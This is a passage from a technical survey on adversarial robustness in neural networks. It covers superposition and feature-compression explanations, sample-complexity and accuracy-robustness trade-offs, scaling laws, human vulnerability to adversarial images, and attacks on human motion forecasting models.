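Overlap makes this task vulnerable only when the network has too few dimensions to compute the right answer for every input. With three classes 120° apart, each score is 1.5 times that class's evidence minus half the total evidence, so the right class always scores highest. In general, a linear network can solve the task exactly with one dimension fewer than the number of classes. With fewer dimensions, it must be wrong on some inputs, even if it is nearly always right on the sparse ones it was trained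 on.

The same task also gives an explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all the directions inside a network leaves the attack formula unchanged, so two networks with the same pattern of overlaps share the same best attacks. If this explanation is right, transfer should depend on how similarly two networks arrange the classes. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by varying how often evidence for different classes occurred together. In each condition, they compared 45 pairs of networks with different starting weights. When the classes were independent, the networks arranged them differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes were linked in pairs, 33% transferred. When each class was linked to its neighbours in a ring, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

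### Vision transformers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in vision transformers, which process an image as a series of small patches. They inserted a bottleneck layer of m dimensions just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared the perturbation's effect on the scores of the uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. A correlation near zero between the measured and predicted effects at every value of m would have refuted the account.

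On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten, one for each class. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The effect also appeared without a bottleneck. In a 384-dimensional layer, stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation from 29 to 6. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

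The highest correlations result partly from the design. In two dimensions, the changes in two class scores usually determine the changes in the other eight, so the score changes an attack causes can't differ much from the predicted pattern.

Another result is harder to explain if superposition is the main cause. Shi and colleagues note that the transformers' robustness to attack stayed low and roughly constant as the bottleneck changed. On CIFAR-10, widening the bottleneck to ten dimensions removed most of the interference between class directions, yet the networks remained easy to fool. Interference in earlier layers might explain this, but the experiment measured only the last layer.

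Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and in a network with plenty of dimensions for its features, that weakness may not be superposition. Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause, though they acknowledge that nobody can yet test this by changing superposition directly in a real network. The survey's assessment is closer to that of Stevinson and colleagues. Controlled examples connect overlapping directions with vulnerability, but how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks remains unresolved.

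### Feature compression

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, propose that networks are fragile because they base their decisions on too few features, so an attacker needs to change only those. This differs from the superposition explanation, in which networks represent too many features.

Their first theorem concerns d examples, each in its own class and each with d coordinates drawn from a bell curve with variance 1. The examples are at least about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that assigns each input the class of the nearest example withstands any perturbation shorter than about √(2d)/2. For d = 3,072, the dimension of CIFAR-10 images, that limit is about 39.

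If a linear network gives each example a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for every other class, the weights for each class must be perpendicular to the other d − 1 examples. This leaves only one possible direction for the weights. An example has a length of about √d, or 55, but its component along that direction is typically shorter than 1. Cancelling this component reduces the correct score to zero. Gao and colleagues prove that a perturbation whose length does not grow with d is enough to change the network's answer. The network's robustness is therefore only about 1/√d of the best possible.

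A second theorem gives the same result for two classes with 2^d examples in total, far more than Vardi and colleagues' proof allows. However, Gao and colleagues assume that the network fits certain scores exactly and do not prove that training produces such a network.

For non-linear networks, they use the angle θ between the gradient of the difference in class scores and the line from an input to the nearest example of another class. If the gradient's length stays roughly constant, the network withstands perturbations only |cos θ| times as large as the best classifier would. Tanay and Griffin used a similar angle to measure boundary tilting.

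The prediction worked well on small artificial problems. In ReLU networks with 17 inputs, the average |cos θ| was 0.153 for one class and 0.150 for the other, and attacks needed 0.155 and 0.146 of the reference distance, respectively. For MNIST, Gao and colleagues erased part of the upper stroke of five 7s until the network classified them as 1s, and assumed that a person would tolerate a change of half the distance between the original and edited images. Based on the angles, attacks should have needed 22% to 33% of this distance, but they needed 25% to 82%.

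A second estimate, which adds up the gradient along the line between the two images, was close for four of the five digits. But this estimate amounts to the difference in scores divided by the slope at the first image, so it mainly tests whether the network is nearly linear there.

Gao and colleagues applied this estimate to four pairs of ImageNet photographs, each pairing an English springer with an Afghan hound. It predicted that successful attacks would need perturbations measuring 3% to 8% of half the distance between the photographs, and the actual attacks needed 6% to 8%. The gradients were almost perpendicular to the lines joining the photographs, but this is weak evidence of a fault in the classifier, because two photographs of dogs also differ in pose and background, which a good classifier should ignore. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the theory still needs extending to more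 general data, architectures and training methods, so calling compression the "root cause" goes beyond their evidence.

### How this fits with non-robust features

Non-robust features are patterns in the data, whereas superposition and compression concern how a network stores and uses them, so both kinds of explanation can be true. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature may be robust if a network stores it perpendicular to the directions that decide the class, and fragile if it interferes with them. Gao and colleagues argue that a non-robust feature may be only the compressed part of a robust one, in which case removing it from the data would discard something a robust classifier needs.

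Gorton and Lewis use superposition to explain why networks can learn from the apparently mislabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues. If a perturbation activates a combination of useful features that interfere with the target, a new network can learn something about the target class from that perturbation. Interference could also explain the adversarial examples that Nakkiran built to fool only one network. Few attacks transferred between Stevinson and colleagues' networks when the networks arranged their classes differently, even though they had learned the same task from the same kind of data.

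## Training data, model size and the trade-off with accuracy

A classifier that resists small perturbations may exist for photographs even though training rarely finds one. There may be too few training examples to identify it, or the network may have too few weights to represent it. Training may also favour a less robust classifier because it is more accurate. If either of the first two explanations is right, more data or larger networks should increase robustness, which is easy to test.

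### How many examples robustness needs

Adversarially trained networks fail mainly on new images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 that withstood attacks on almost all of its training images but only 47% of test images. Without attacks, it classified about 87% of test images correctly.

"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" analyses how many examples robustness requires in a problem with two classes whose averages are θ and −θ. Each input is its class average plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. Suppose every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is half of d^(1/4).

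A learner can multiply a single example by its label (+1 or −1) and use the result as the weights w of a linear classifier. Each weight is then the correct value plus noise of size σ. For a new input from the positive class, the score w·x averages about d, with a standard deviation of about σ²√d = d/4. The average score is about four standard deviations above zero, so the classifier is almost always right.

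When σ is large, most of each weight is noise with an average size of about 0.8σ. As with any linear classifier, the worst change of ε per coordinate lowers the score by ε times the total size of the weights, here about 0.8εσd. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, and the attack then lowers the score by about 0.8εσd/√n. Keeping this below d requires

n > 0.64·ε²σ²,

which grows in proportion to ε²√d. For d = 10,000, a classifier learned from one example misclassifies about one clean input in 20,000, but a perturbation of 0.25 per coordinate fools it on more than half. Three examples are enough to bring the error under attack below 1%. The theorem describes how the requirement grows with dimension, and a gap this small does not show that CIFAR-10 has too few images.

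Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learning method can do much better. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is some vector z. The attacker subtracts z from every positive input and adds it to every negative one. Given what the learner knows, the two classes now have identical distributions, so no classifier can beat chance. When n is below about ε²√d/log d, the learner has so little information about θ that z is small enough to fit within the attacker's budget. The same perturbation works against every learner, so adversarial examples transfer in this setting too.

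The requirement also depends on the type of data. If every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1, a classifier can first round its input, which removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is again enough. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training digits a network needed to become robust. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

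In experiments on SVHN, a dataset of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers have used image generators to make more. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that earlier groups had trained on as many as 50 million generated images, and that the best robust accuracy had reached 71.07%. Their network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%. Architectures and training methods had also improved, so data does not explain the whole rise from 47%.

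### Why the most accurate classifier can be fragile

More data would not help if accuracy and robustness required different classifiers. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem where they do. The label y is +1 or −1. One reliable feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

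With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label only 51% of the time, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 weak features is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, which reduces the accuracy of a classifier based on their average to 0.1%. The reliable feature hardly changes, so a classifier that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

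No classifier can combine the advantages of both. The attack makes an input whose reliable feature is correct look exactly like a natural input of the other class whose reliable feature is wrong. Such natural inputs make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% accuracy has to label at least four fifths of them by their weak features, so it mislabels at least four fifths of the attacked inputs that look like them. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%, however much data it learned from.

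The weak features are what Ilyas and colleagues later called non-robust features. Tsipras and colleagues also found signs of the trade-off in real images. On MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few training images but lowered it with many.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that this trade-off is not inherent in image data. If any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and resists any perturbation smaller than r. Pal and colleagues make a similar argument about separated classes. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one colour value, about seven times the standard perturbation budget. In the other three datasets, the distance was at least three times the budget,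 after excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images.

Yang and colleagues point out that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' example are not separated, because the bell curves overlap. But a sample from that example would pass the same test, because samples from overlapping classes can be far apart in high dimensions. Among 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features, the closest two from different classes would differ by about 4 in some feature, or roughly 70 times the perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements describe the available images and not the full distribution. They have therefore shown that a trade-off need not exist, but whether one exists for photographs remains open.

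Their training experiments give better evidence that current methods fall short of what is possible. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 93% on training images and 44% on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting, improved one method from 48.6% to 52.3% but slightly worsened ordinary adversarial training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise well.

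Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES, the method that dropout improved, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They divided robust error into ordinary mistakes and correctly classified inputs that a perturbation within the budget could push across the decision boundary. Training can give more weight to either. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) contrasts Tsipras and colleagues' example, where robustness and accuracy conflict however large the training set is, with trade-offs that disappear as the training set grows.

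In practice, robust models are still less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared them with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture and found that their clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. However, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 87.49% for all 98. Better training has evidently improved both robustness and clean accuracy, which suggests that much of the earlier loss in clean accuracy was avoidable.

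### The law of robustness

A network may also need many more weights to be robust than to be accurate. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of L2 distance. Suppose a model with p adjustable parameters fits n examples in d dimensions, scaled to a length of about 1. If the labels contain random noise and the model fits them more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

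√(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors. With about as many parameters as examples, the constant must be of order √d, or 55 for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images. A constant that does not grow with d requires about n·d parameters.

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before seeing the data. If the inputs have concentration of measure, the function is nearly constant on most of them, so either the inputs where it is near +1 or those where it is near −1 have a total probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that the function fits n random labels is therefore about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

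The bound is nearly the best possible, because a function with n(d + 1) parameters can fit all the labels while keeping its slope below a constant. The function consists of one smooth bump around each training example.

Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to real networks in a comparison they call highly speculative. They guessed that ImageNet's effective dimension is a few orders of magnitude below its number of pixels, and estimated that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust ImageNet networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion.

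The law gives a minimum size for a robust network, but a network of that size is not guaranteed to be robust. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, notes that one class of models with random features stays fragile at every size. The law also applies only when a model fits noise in the labels. Without that noise, a small smooth model could be perfectly accurate, and even with it, stopping training early can prevent the law from applying. Finally, the law bounds the model's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may be far from any image, and does not predict robust accuracy on new images.

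The factor of d also depends on the shape of the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) dropped the assumption of concentration, but this removed the factor of d from the bound involving p. Peter proved that a weaker kind of concentration is enough to keep the factor if the number of parameters is not too large relative to the number of examples. Measurements by Prescott and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 images are not very concentrated, so it is uncertain how far the law applies to them.

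### What happens as networks and datasets grow

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness changes with scale. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, using generators of varying quality. For images of a given quality, they fitted the loss under attack to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. Better generated images lowered both B and E.

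The fitted formula predicted which combinations of model size and data would make the best use of computation. A network trained according to the formula reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. A smaller network, with 79 million parameters, reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, higher than that of an earlier network with 267 million parameters trained with the same amount of computation. The earlier network was too large for its dataset, so adding parameters alone was not the best way to improve it.

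The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the study's best network. An extrapolation this far could easily be wrong, and it assumes that neither architectures nor training methods improve.

Bartoldson and colleagues then tested whether people could do better. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 perturbed test images that the best network had misclassified, and got about 64% of them right. Assuming that people would correctly classify all 7,371 other images, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

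The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Some benchmark errors therefore come from perturbations that change what an image shows, even at 8/255.

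These results make 100% an unreasonable target for this benchmark, but they don't establish 90% as a human limit. The raters were few and not independent, and they also made mistakes on the original versions of these images, where their accuracy was about 25 points higher. The agreement with the formula could be partly luck.

In Bunzel's survey of July 2026, whose newest models date from 2024, the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 75.28%, from a network with 93.6% clean accuracy. This is well below both the predicted ceiling and the estimate for people. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the 30 robust models average 46.69% robust accuracy, and the best exceed 60%.

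Studies of larger datasets have had mixed results. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data lowered the success rate of attacks by an average of 3.2%, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more. But the attacks used random noise, masks and changes of style rather than gradients, so the results provide little evidence about worst-case perturbations.

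Vision-language models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues note that this is true of CLIP despite its massive training set. In Bartoldson and colleagues' test, GPT-4 classified only 44% of the 2,629 images correctly, although the attack had targeted a different network.

Robustness also does not make a network classify images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared four robust ImageNet models with 60 people who chose between two categories for each image. The models predicted individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance, while the majority choice of other people predicted them at least 85% of the time. On images designed to make two other models disagree, all four predicted people's choices better than chance but worse than the human majority did.

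### Whether people are robust

Several arguments in this field take human vision as proof that a robust classifier is possible. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, adding a layer to each network that blurred images roughly as the eye does. The perturbation budget was 32/255, large enough to see. The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

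People made more mistakes on the perturbed images than on clean ones. They also made more mistakes than on images with the same perturbation added upside down, so lower image quality was not the whole cause. When neither answer was correct, as with an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", people chose the attacker's class more often than chance. With unlimited time, they generally recognised the original object.

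*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that changes as small as 2/255 influenced people's choices even when they had no time limit. In one experiment, people saw two copies of the same picture, of an omelette for example, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and chose which looked more like a cat. Across four pairs of classes, people chose the copy that the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations chose that copy on 85.3% of trials.

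The bias was statistically reliable, but people were far from fooled. The two copies differed only in their perturbations, so even a faint influence could affect the choice. When people classified single images, they made relatively few mistakes even with perturbations of 16/255. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This fits the idea that some non-robust features are faint parts of patterns people use, though people give them much less weight.

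Earlier studies disagreed about how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could often anticipate a network's wrong label. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that controlling for the choice of images and answers reduced this agreement to near chance. Many of the images in these studies were obviously altered or entirely artificial, so the results do not settle how people respond to subtle perturbations.

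These experiments also can't fully compare networks with people. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so every attack on people has been a transfer attack, using perturbations made on networks. Networks can look much more robust under transfer attacks than under direct ones, as Mądry and colleagues' defended network did against perturbations made on an ordinary network. Elsayed and colleagues therefore leave open whether people with unlimited time are robust or whether perturbations made on networks fail to transfer to them.

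Human vision therefore shows that a classifier can recognise photographs and withstand perturbations that defeat ordinary networks. Some small perturbations might still fool people, and robustness might still reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, and suggest that the networks may do this by using fragile patterns that people ignore.

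## How far small perturbations mislead models that forecast human motion

Nearly all the experiments described so far used image classifiers. A motion forecasting model takes a pose sequence, the positions of a person's joints over successive video frames, and predicts where those joints will be over the next second or so. A robot working beside people could use such forecasts to keep clear of a moving arm, and a car could use them to anticipate a pedestrian's next step. Few experiments have tested whether adversarial perturbations mislead these models.

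### The task and its models

Motion forecasting models usually take 10 to 50 frames of past movement as input, which is 0.4 to 2 seconds at 25 frames per second. Each frame has three coordinates for each of about 22 joints. With 22 joints, ten frames contain 660 numbers and fifty contain 3,300, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 image. The models usually predict up to 25 future frames, or one second.

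The standard score is the mean per joint position error (MPJPE), the average distance between the forecast and true joint positions. For J joints and T forecast frames it is

(1/JT) · Σₜ Σⱼ ‖x̂ⱼ,ₜ − xⱼ,ₜ‖₂,

where x̂ⱼ,ₜ is the forecast position of joint j in frame t and xⱼ,ₜ is the true one. If half the joints are exactly right and the other half are 100 mm off, the error is 50 mm. Some studies average over all the forecast frames, and others report the error at one moment, such as 400 milliseconds ahead.

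Most forecasters use one of four designs or a combination of them:

- Graph convolutional networks treat the joints as linked points and update each joint's features with a weighted mix of the features of other joints.
- Convolutional networks treat joints and frames as a grid, like the pixels of an image.
- Attention models compare the latest movement with earlier parts of the input and give more weight to the parts that resemble it.
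- Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) use plain fully connected layers, which mix values across joints and across frames.

The main dataset is Human3.6M, in which seven actors perform 15 everyday actions such as walking, eating and talking on the phone. For the CMU dataset, twelve cameras captured movements in a room at Carnegie Mellon University. 3DPW contains 60 sequences recorded in real-world settings.

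A forecaster is useful only if it does better than assuming the person will freeze. Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif (2025), in *Scriboora*, calculated that repeating the last observed pose gives an error of 88.2 mm at 400 milliseconds and 136.6 mm at one second on Human3.6M. The best results they could reproduce were 57.5 mm and 105.3 mm, only about 30 mm better at each horizon. A perturbation that adds more than that to the error therefore makes the forecast less accurate than repeating the last pose.

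Forecasting models do not output class labels, so gradient attacks on them are designed to increase the forecast error as much as possible within the allowed perturbation size. An attack's success is measured by how much the error grows, and no measure corresponds exactly to robust accuracy. As with classifiers, a stronger attack might do more damage than the ones tried.

### Perturbations that keep the body plausible

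Researchers first evaluated such attacks in 2023, on four forecasters built from graph or ordinary convolutions. They scaled the maximum perturbation to the size of the body, because a fixed limit in millimetres would allow a larger relative change for a child than for a tall adult.

They also penalised the attack for changing bone lengths or the joints' acceleration. Without these penalties, an attack could stretch the forearm by moving the wrist and elbow in opposite directions, or make the joints tremble, which can be obvious in the movement even when the change in each frame is tiny. At 25 frames per second, a joint that alternates each frame between 1 mm on one side of its true path and 1 mm on the other gains an acceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, about a quarter of that due to gravity.

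Even with these restrictions, the attack greatly increased the errors of all four models. At 400 milliseconds on Human3.6M, the smallest budget tested raised one graph model's error from 61.3 to 154.6 mm and a convolutional model's from 60.6 to 208.0 mm. Under attack, both models did far worse than simply repeating the last pose, which gives an error of 88.2 mm.

The four models' robustness had no clear relation to their accuracy without an attack. The convolutional model's error was 0.7 mm lower than the graph model's on clean inputs but 53 mm higher under attack. A forecaster's published error is therefore of little use for predicting how it behaves under attack.

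The researchers also gave the perturbed sequences to an action classifier, which mostly still recognised the motion. This is weak evidence that a perturbed walk still looks like a walk to people, and so that the forecast should not have changed much. The perturbations were chosen to fool the forecaster, and an attack on one network need not affect a network trained for another task, so the classifier could recognise the motion even if people would notice the change.

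Tests with people are a more direct check. *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2026) reports that earlier attacks on skeleton data left visible, noise-like jitter, and tests a less noticeable attack with human participants. The paper studies action recognition, but the same problem arises in forecasting, where the input is also a moving skeleton.

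### Six forecasters under simpler attacks

Medina and Loh (2024), in *Fooling Neural Networks for Motion Forecasting via Adversarial Attacks*, attacked six models without penalizing perturbations that stretched bones or made joints tremble. STS-GCN and PGBIG are graph networks, HRI and MMA combine graph networks with attention, and siMLPe and MotionMixer are MLPs. Several first convert each joint's path into a sum of slow and fast oscillations, but MotionMixer takes displacements, the changes in position from one frame to the next.

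The main attack was the fast gradient sign method, repeated for ten small steps. Medina and Loh multiplied ε by the vertical extent of the input. For a standing height of 1.7 metres, each coordinate can change by up to 1.7 mm at ε = 0.001 and 17 mm at ε = 0.01. A version with momentum, which carries over part of each step's direction to the next, gave nearly the same results.

They also adapted DeepFool, an attack designed to find the shortest way across a classifier's decision boundary. It treats the network as linear, steps to where the boundary would then be, and repeats. A forecaster has no such boundary, so they applied the same step formula to its output and averaged the gradients over the forecast frames. This version sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, which differs from model to model.

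The table gives each model's average error in millimetres on Human3.6M. The number in brackets is the size of the change to the input. Medina and Loh give no unit for it, but for models that use joint positions, the values are consistent with an average shift per joint in millimetres.

| Model | No attack | Iterative attack, ε = 0.001 | Iterative attack, ε = 0.01 | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
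| STS-GCN | 74.7 | 86.1 (1.3) | 239.5 (13.1) | 89.5 (2.6) |
| PGBIG | 75.2 | 96.9 (0.3) | 173.7 (2.3) | 86.7 (0.9) |
| HRI | 66.4 | 115.2 (1.2) | 264.1 (11.5) | 82.1 (0.7) |
| MMA | 65.3 | 107.1 (1.2) | 250.8 (11.7) | 79.7 (0.7) |
| siMLPe | 67.5 | 131.3 (1.1) | 281.1 (10.7) | 86.9 (0.9) |
| MotionMixer | 71.2 | 72.3 (0.02) | 84.1 (0.2) | 101.9 (2.6) |

At the smaller budget, moving siMLPe's input joints by about a millimetre nearly doubled its error, from 67.5 to 131.3 mm. Repeating the last pose would have an average error of roughly 90 mm over the whole second, judging from the values at 400 milliseconds and one second. At ε = 0.001, siMLPe, HRI and MMA were clearly worse than repeating the last pose, and PGBIG was slightly worse.

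At ε = 0.01, the errors of HRI, MMA and siMLPe roughly quadrupled. These perturbations moved the joints by about 11 mm on average, which could well be visible as jitter because nothing in the attack kept the movement smooth. For one walking sequence, STS-GCN's error rose from 48 mm to 53 mm at ε = 0.001, 109 mm at ε = 0.01 and 593 mm at ε = 0.1. The forecast skeleton collapsed at ε = 0.1, but at that budget the attack could move every coordinate by a tenth of the body's vertical extent.

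Medina and Loh could test only three of the models on 3DPW and on AMASS, a large collection of motion-capture recordings. With ε = 0.01, siMLPe's error rose from 37.5 to 189.8 mm on AMASS and from 41.3 to 189.5 mm on 3DPW. STS-GCN's error started much higher and rose by just under 80% on both.

Errors in published scores are common in this field, so the models' scores on unperturbed inputs need checking too. Bermuth and colleagues audited 21 forecasting methods and found bugs in the scoring code for STS-GCN and MotionMixer. Correcting the bugs raised STS-GCN's published error at one second from 75.6 mm to 117.0 mm, and MotionMixer's from 111.0 mm to 117.9 mm. Medina and Loh used their own scoring code and obtained 117.0 mm for STS-GCN and 117.1 mm for MotionMixer, so these bugs do not seem to have affected their comparison.

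### Whether MotionMixer resists attack

Medina and Loh conclude that MotionMixer is the most robust of the six models, and attribute this to its use of displacements. At ε = 0.001, MotionMixer's error rose by 1%, compared with 16% to 94% for the others, but the attack also changed its input far less than the others'.

The cause is that ε is scaled to the range of values in the input. A standing body spans well over a metre vertically, but joints move only a short way between frames. If the vertical displacements in an input span 20 mm, then ε = 0.001 allows a change of 0.02 mm. The measured change to MotionMixer's input was 0.02, compared with 1.1 to 1.3 for four of the other five models. The comparison is therefore unequal, since those four models faced perturbations more than fifty times as large.

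Dividing the added error by the size of the change gives a rough measure of sensitivity. MotionMixer's error rose by 1.1 mm for a change of 0.02, or about 55 mm per unit. The error of siMLPe, the least robust model in the table at this budget, rose by 63.8 mm for a change of 1.1, or about 58 mm per unit. By this measure, the two models are almost equally sensitive.

MotionMixer may be less sensitive than the ratio suggests, because the figure of 0.02 is heavily rounded and measures a change in displacement, not position. Shifting ten successive displacements by 0.02 mm in the same direction moves the final position by 0.2 mm.

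DeepFool made larger changes to MotionMixer's input, and the ranking on Human3.6M reversed. MotionMixer's error rose by 43%, the most of any model, while STS-GCN's rose by only 20% for a change of the same reported size, 2.6. The other four models' errors rose by 15% to 29%, but their inputs also changed much less.

The results on the other datasets fit the original claim better. DeepFool changed MotionMixer's input by about as much on AMASS and 3DPW as on Human3.6M, but raised the model's error by at most 1% on those two datasets. It raised STS-GCN's error by 9% on both. MotionMixer might be more robust on those datasets, or this version of DeepFool might have failed to find the harmful directions, because averaging the gradients over time discards information about which future frames the perturbation affects. Image classifiers have often looked robust because attacks failed in this way.

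The evidence therefore doesn't establish that displacements protect a forecaster. A fairer test would convert every perturbation into joint positions, give all six models the same budget in millimetres, and attack each one with many more than ten steps.

### Turning or shifting the whole body

Medina and Loh also turned the whole body around a vertical axis, shifted it sideways, or made it up to 30% larger or smaller. Turning and shifting leave every distance between joints unchanged, so a person would see the same movement from a different viewpoint. Most of the models still made larger errors. Turning a walking person by 240° visibly changed the forecasts.

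STS-GCN was the most sensitive to these changes. MotionMixer's error barely changed when the body shifted, because the model uses displacements, which are the differences in a joint's position between frames. Adding the same amount to a joint's position in every frame leaves these differences unchanged, so most of the model's input stays the same.

These are not adversarial perturbations in the usual sense, because a large turn moves many joints by tens of centimetres and is chosen without searching for the worst direction. Medina and Loh describe the altered sequences as outside the distribution of the training data. A model trained on few examples of people facing a certain way may not have learned to forecast their movements.

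Designers can also remove some of this sensitivity before the data reach the network. Bermuth and colleagues subtract the mid-hip position in the last input frame from every joint position, then add it back to the forecast. Any shift of the whole body then cancels exactly, whatever the network has learned. No similar step removes a perturbation that moves each joint by a different amount.

### The noise of a real pose detector

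Most benchmarks use very accurate joint positions from motion-capture equipment, but a robot or car would normally have to estimate them from camera images. Bermuth and colleagues measured how much the resulting errors affect forecasts by running a detector on the Human3.6M videos, using several cameras at once, and giving its output to forecasting models. They then compared each forecast with the person's true movement from the motion-capture recordings.

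The detector misplaced joints by an average of 63 mm, and about 12% of joints by more than 10 cm. These errors differ from the random noise that earlier studies added. Independent noise averages out over many frames, but a detector may place the wrist too close to the elbow in every frame, and averaging does not remove that error.

The models had first trained on about eleven and a half hours of clean movement from other datasets. The table shows how far their predictions one second ahead were from the true movement, in millimetres. Bermuth and colleagues adapted the MotionConformer model from speech recognition.

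| Input and training | MotionConformer | EMPMP | EqMotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input, clean training | 149 | 165 | 156 |
| Detector input, clean training | 228 | 229 | 856 |
| Detector input, training with random noise | 199 | 204 | training failed |
| Detector input, training from scratch on detector poses | 183 | 195 | 185 |
| Detector input, clean training and then detector poses | 177 | not tested | not tested |

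Detector noise added 79 mm to MotionConformer's error. Further training on just under two hours of the detector's output removed 51 mm of this, about two thirds. For forecasts 400 milliseconds ahead, the same training removed only about a third of the added error, lowering the total error from 118 to 94.8 mm, compared with 51.6 mm for clean input. Short forecasts stay close to the last observed pose, so they probably carry over more of the detector's error in that pose.

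This training needs no motion-capture equipment, because the model learns to predict the detector's later poses from its earlier ones. But checking forecasts against the detector's poses underestimates their error. Before the extra training, MotionConformer's error at 400 milliseconds was 94.2 mm against the detector's later poses and 118 mm against the true movement.

EqMotion had one of the lowest errors on clean data, but its error rose more than fivefold on detector input. After training from scratch on detector poses, it was nearly as accurate as MotionConformer. Low error on clean data therefore did not indicate tolerance for ordinary noise, just as it had not indicated robustness to attack in the 2023 evaluation.

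Comparing these results with the attacks roughly shows how much choosing the perturbation matters. Joint errors averaging 63 mm added 79 mm to MotionConformer's error at one second, while a chosen shift of about 1 mm added 64 mm to siMLPe's average error. Per millimetre of perturbation, the chosen shift added more than fifty times as much error, but this ratio is only an indication because the two experiments used different models, sets of joints and ways of scoring. It is consistent with image classifiers, where random noise has to be many times larger than an adversarial perturbation to do the same damage. Neither Medina and Loh nor Bermuth and colleagues tested random and chosen perturbations of the same size on the same forecaster, which a proper measurement would require.

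Training with random noise of 25 mm in each coordinate recovered 29 of the 79 mm for MotionConformer but slightly increased its errors on clean input. *Breaking the Passive Learning Trap* (2025) describes a related method that corrupts parts of the past movement and trains the network to restore them. Neither method is adversarial training, and results with image classifiers give little reason to expect that random noise would protect a forecaster from a determined attacker.

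### Who could change the joints

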